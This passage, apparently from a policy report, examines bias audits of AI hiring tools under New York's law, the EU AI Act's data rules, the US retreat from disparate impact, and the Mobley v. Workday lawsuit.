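The tenth employer can post the pooled ratio of 0.94 even though its own Black applicants are less than half as likely to be selected as its White applicants. This might happen because it recruits for a different kind of job or sets a stricter threshold. For that employer, the pooled audit tests the system on other people under other conditions. Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has. Lotfinia and colleagues saw this effect when they combined X-rays from two hospitals.

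Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens Bank, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law allows this, but applicants learn little from shared results about the particular employer they are applying to.

Some audits use no data from real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few records, and about 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one of those reports, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they would show no bias whatever the tool did.

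For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview far fewer than half of its applicants. If two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them come from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

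Missing data adds to the doubt, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's first example, this information is missing for 250 people. If all of them were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 if the tool rejected them all, and rise to 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

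### The European Union's data rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, welfare and policing. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system is intended to be used, as far as that purpose requires. A developer selling a welfare model in Sweden could not simply assume that Dutch records were good enough.

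Developers must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. Where appropriate, their instructions to buyers must report how the system performs for the groups it is meant to be used on.

These rules address distribution shift more directly than the British or New York ones. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" data and does not require equal error rates, and the training experiments showed that representative data may still leave an error gap.

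The duties also do not apply yet, so nobody can study whether companies obey them. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them after the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

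### The American retreat from disparate impact

In American law, a neutral rule can be discriminatory because of its effects, a doctrine called disparate impact. The Supreme Court adopted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or test scores, which excluded far more Black workers and had no proven link to job performance. Congress later wrote the doctrine into employment law. A claimant must first show that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served as well.

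In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told staff to close pending complaints that relied on the doctrine. In December the Department of Justice removed the doctrine from the rules for organisations it funds, which include many police departments.

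The department's change matters most where only the government could act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under this kind of funding rule. Rejected job applicants can still sue, because their right to do so comes from an employment statute, which a president can't repeal.

The order's defenders say the doctrine treats unequal results as suspect even where nobody meant to discriminate. Employers who fear a lawsuit then have a reason to balance their numbers by race, which is itself unequal treatment. Selection rates also don't account for qualifications, so an accurate and fair tool can have a low impact ratio if a larger share of one group's applicants have the required licence.

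Supporters of disparate impact reply that the employer can raise this point in its defence, and that the ratio is only the first step in the legal test. They add that software has no intentions to uncover. A law against intentional discrimination would not have covered the racial gap in the American health software, and replacing cost with a better label is the kind of less discriminatory alternative that the doctrine is meant to find.

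The critics are right that a ratio alone proves little, and a cautious company may well adjust its numbers to avoid the legal cost of explaining them. These are reasons to demand better evidence about qualifications rather than to remove liability for effects, because without that liability a company has less reason to look for a faulty label.

Since January 2026, Illinois law has banned uses of AI in employment decisions that are discriminatory in intent or effect, and has required employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence, including the quality of the tests and how the employer responded to the results. This gives California employers a reason to test, whereas employers in New York may fear what an audit will reveal.

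### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these laws is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections, many of them within minutes. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. New York's law, by contrast, puts its duties on employers and employment agencies, which often can't see how a vendor's model works.

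In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the disputed claims in the AI bias case against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She ruled that California law can apply even to applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue.

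Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks "only at job qualifications" and not at protected traits. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, which concerns a tool's effects. The court has not decided whether the software has a disparate impact. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools. That figure indicates how large the case could be but doesn't measure unfair treatment. If the case goes further, the claimants' lawyers can demand selection records that no employer has had to publish.

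### Whether error gaps have shrunk

Even full compliance with New York's law would not show whether hiring tools make fewer errors about any group, because the audits count only selections. Suppose a tool selects the best half of the men and a random half of the women. The impact ratio is 1, but the tool has rejected many of the best women. To find that error, an auditor would need to know which rejected applicants could have done the job, and employers rarely find out.

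Trends are also hard to establish. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports reused data from the same period as the earlier ones, and most did not make clear whether the tool had changed. A rise in the published ratios could mean that tools had improved or that employers with poor results had stopped publishing.

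In Britain, the laboratory's tests of the old and new police algorithms come closer to a before-and-after comparison. The new algorithm had smaller gaps in error rates between groups, but this is weak evidence that the equality duty caused the improvement, since suppliers had commercial reasons to improve their products anyway. Police forces also cannot start using the new algorithm until 2027.
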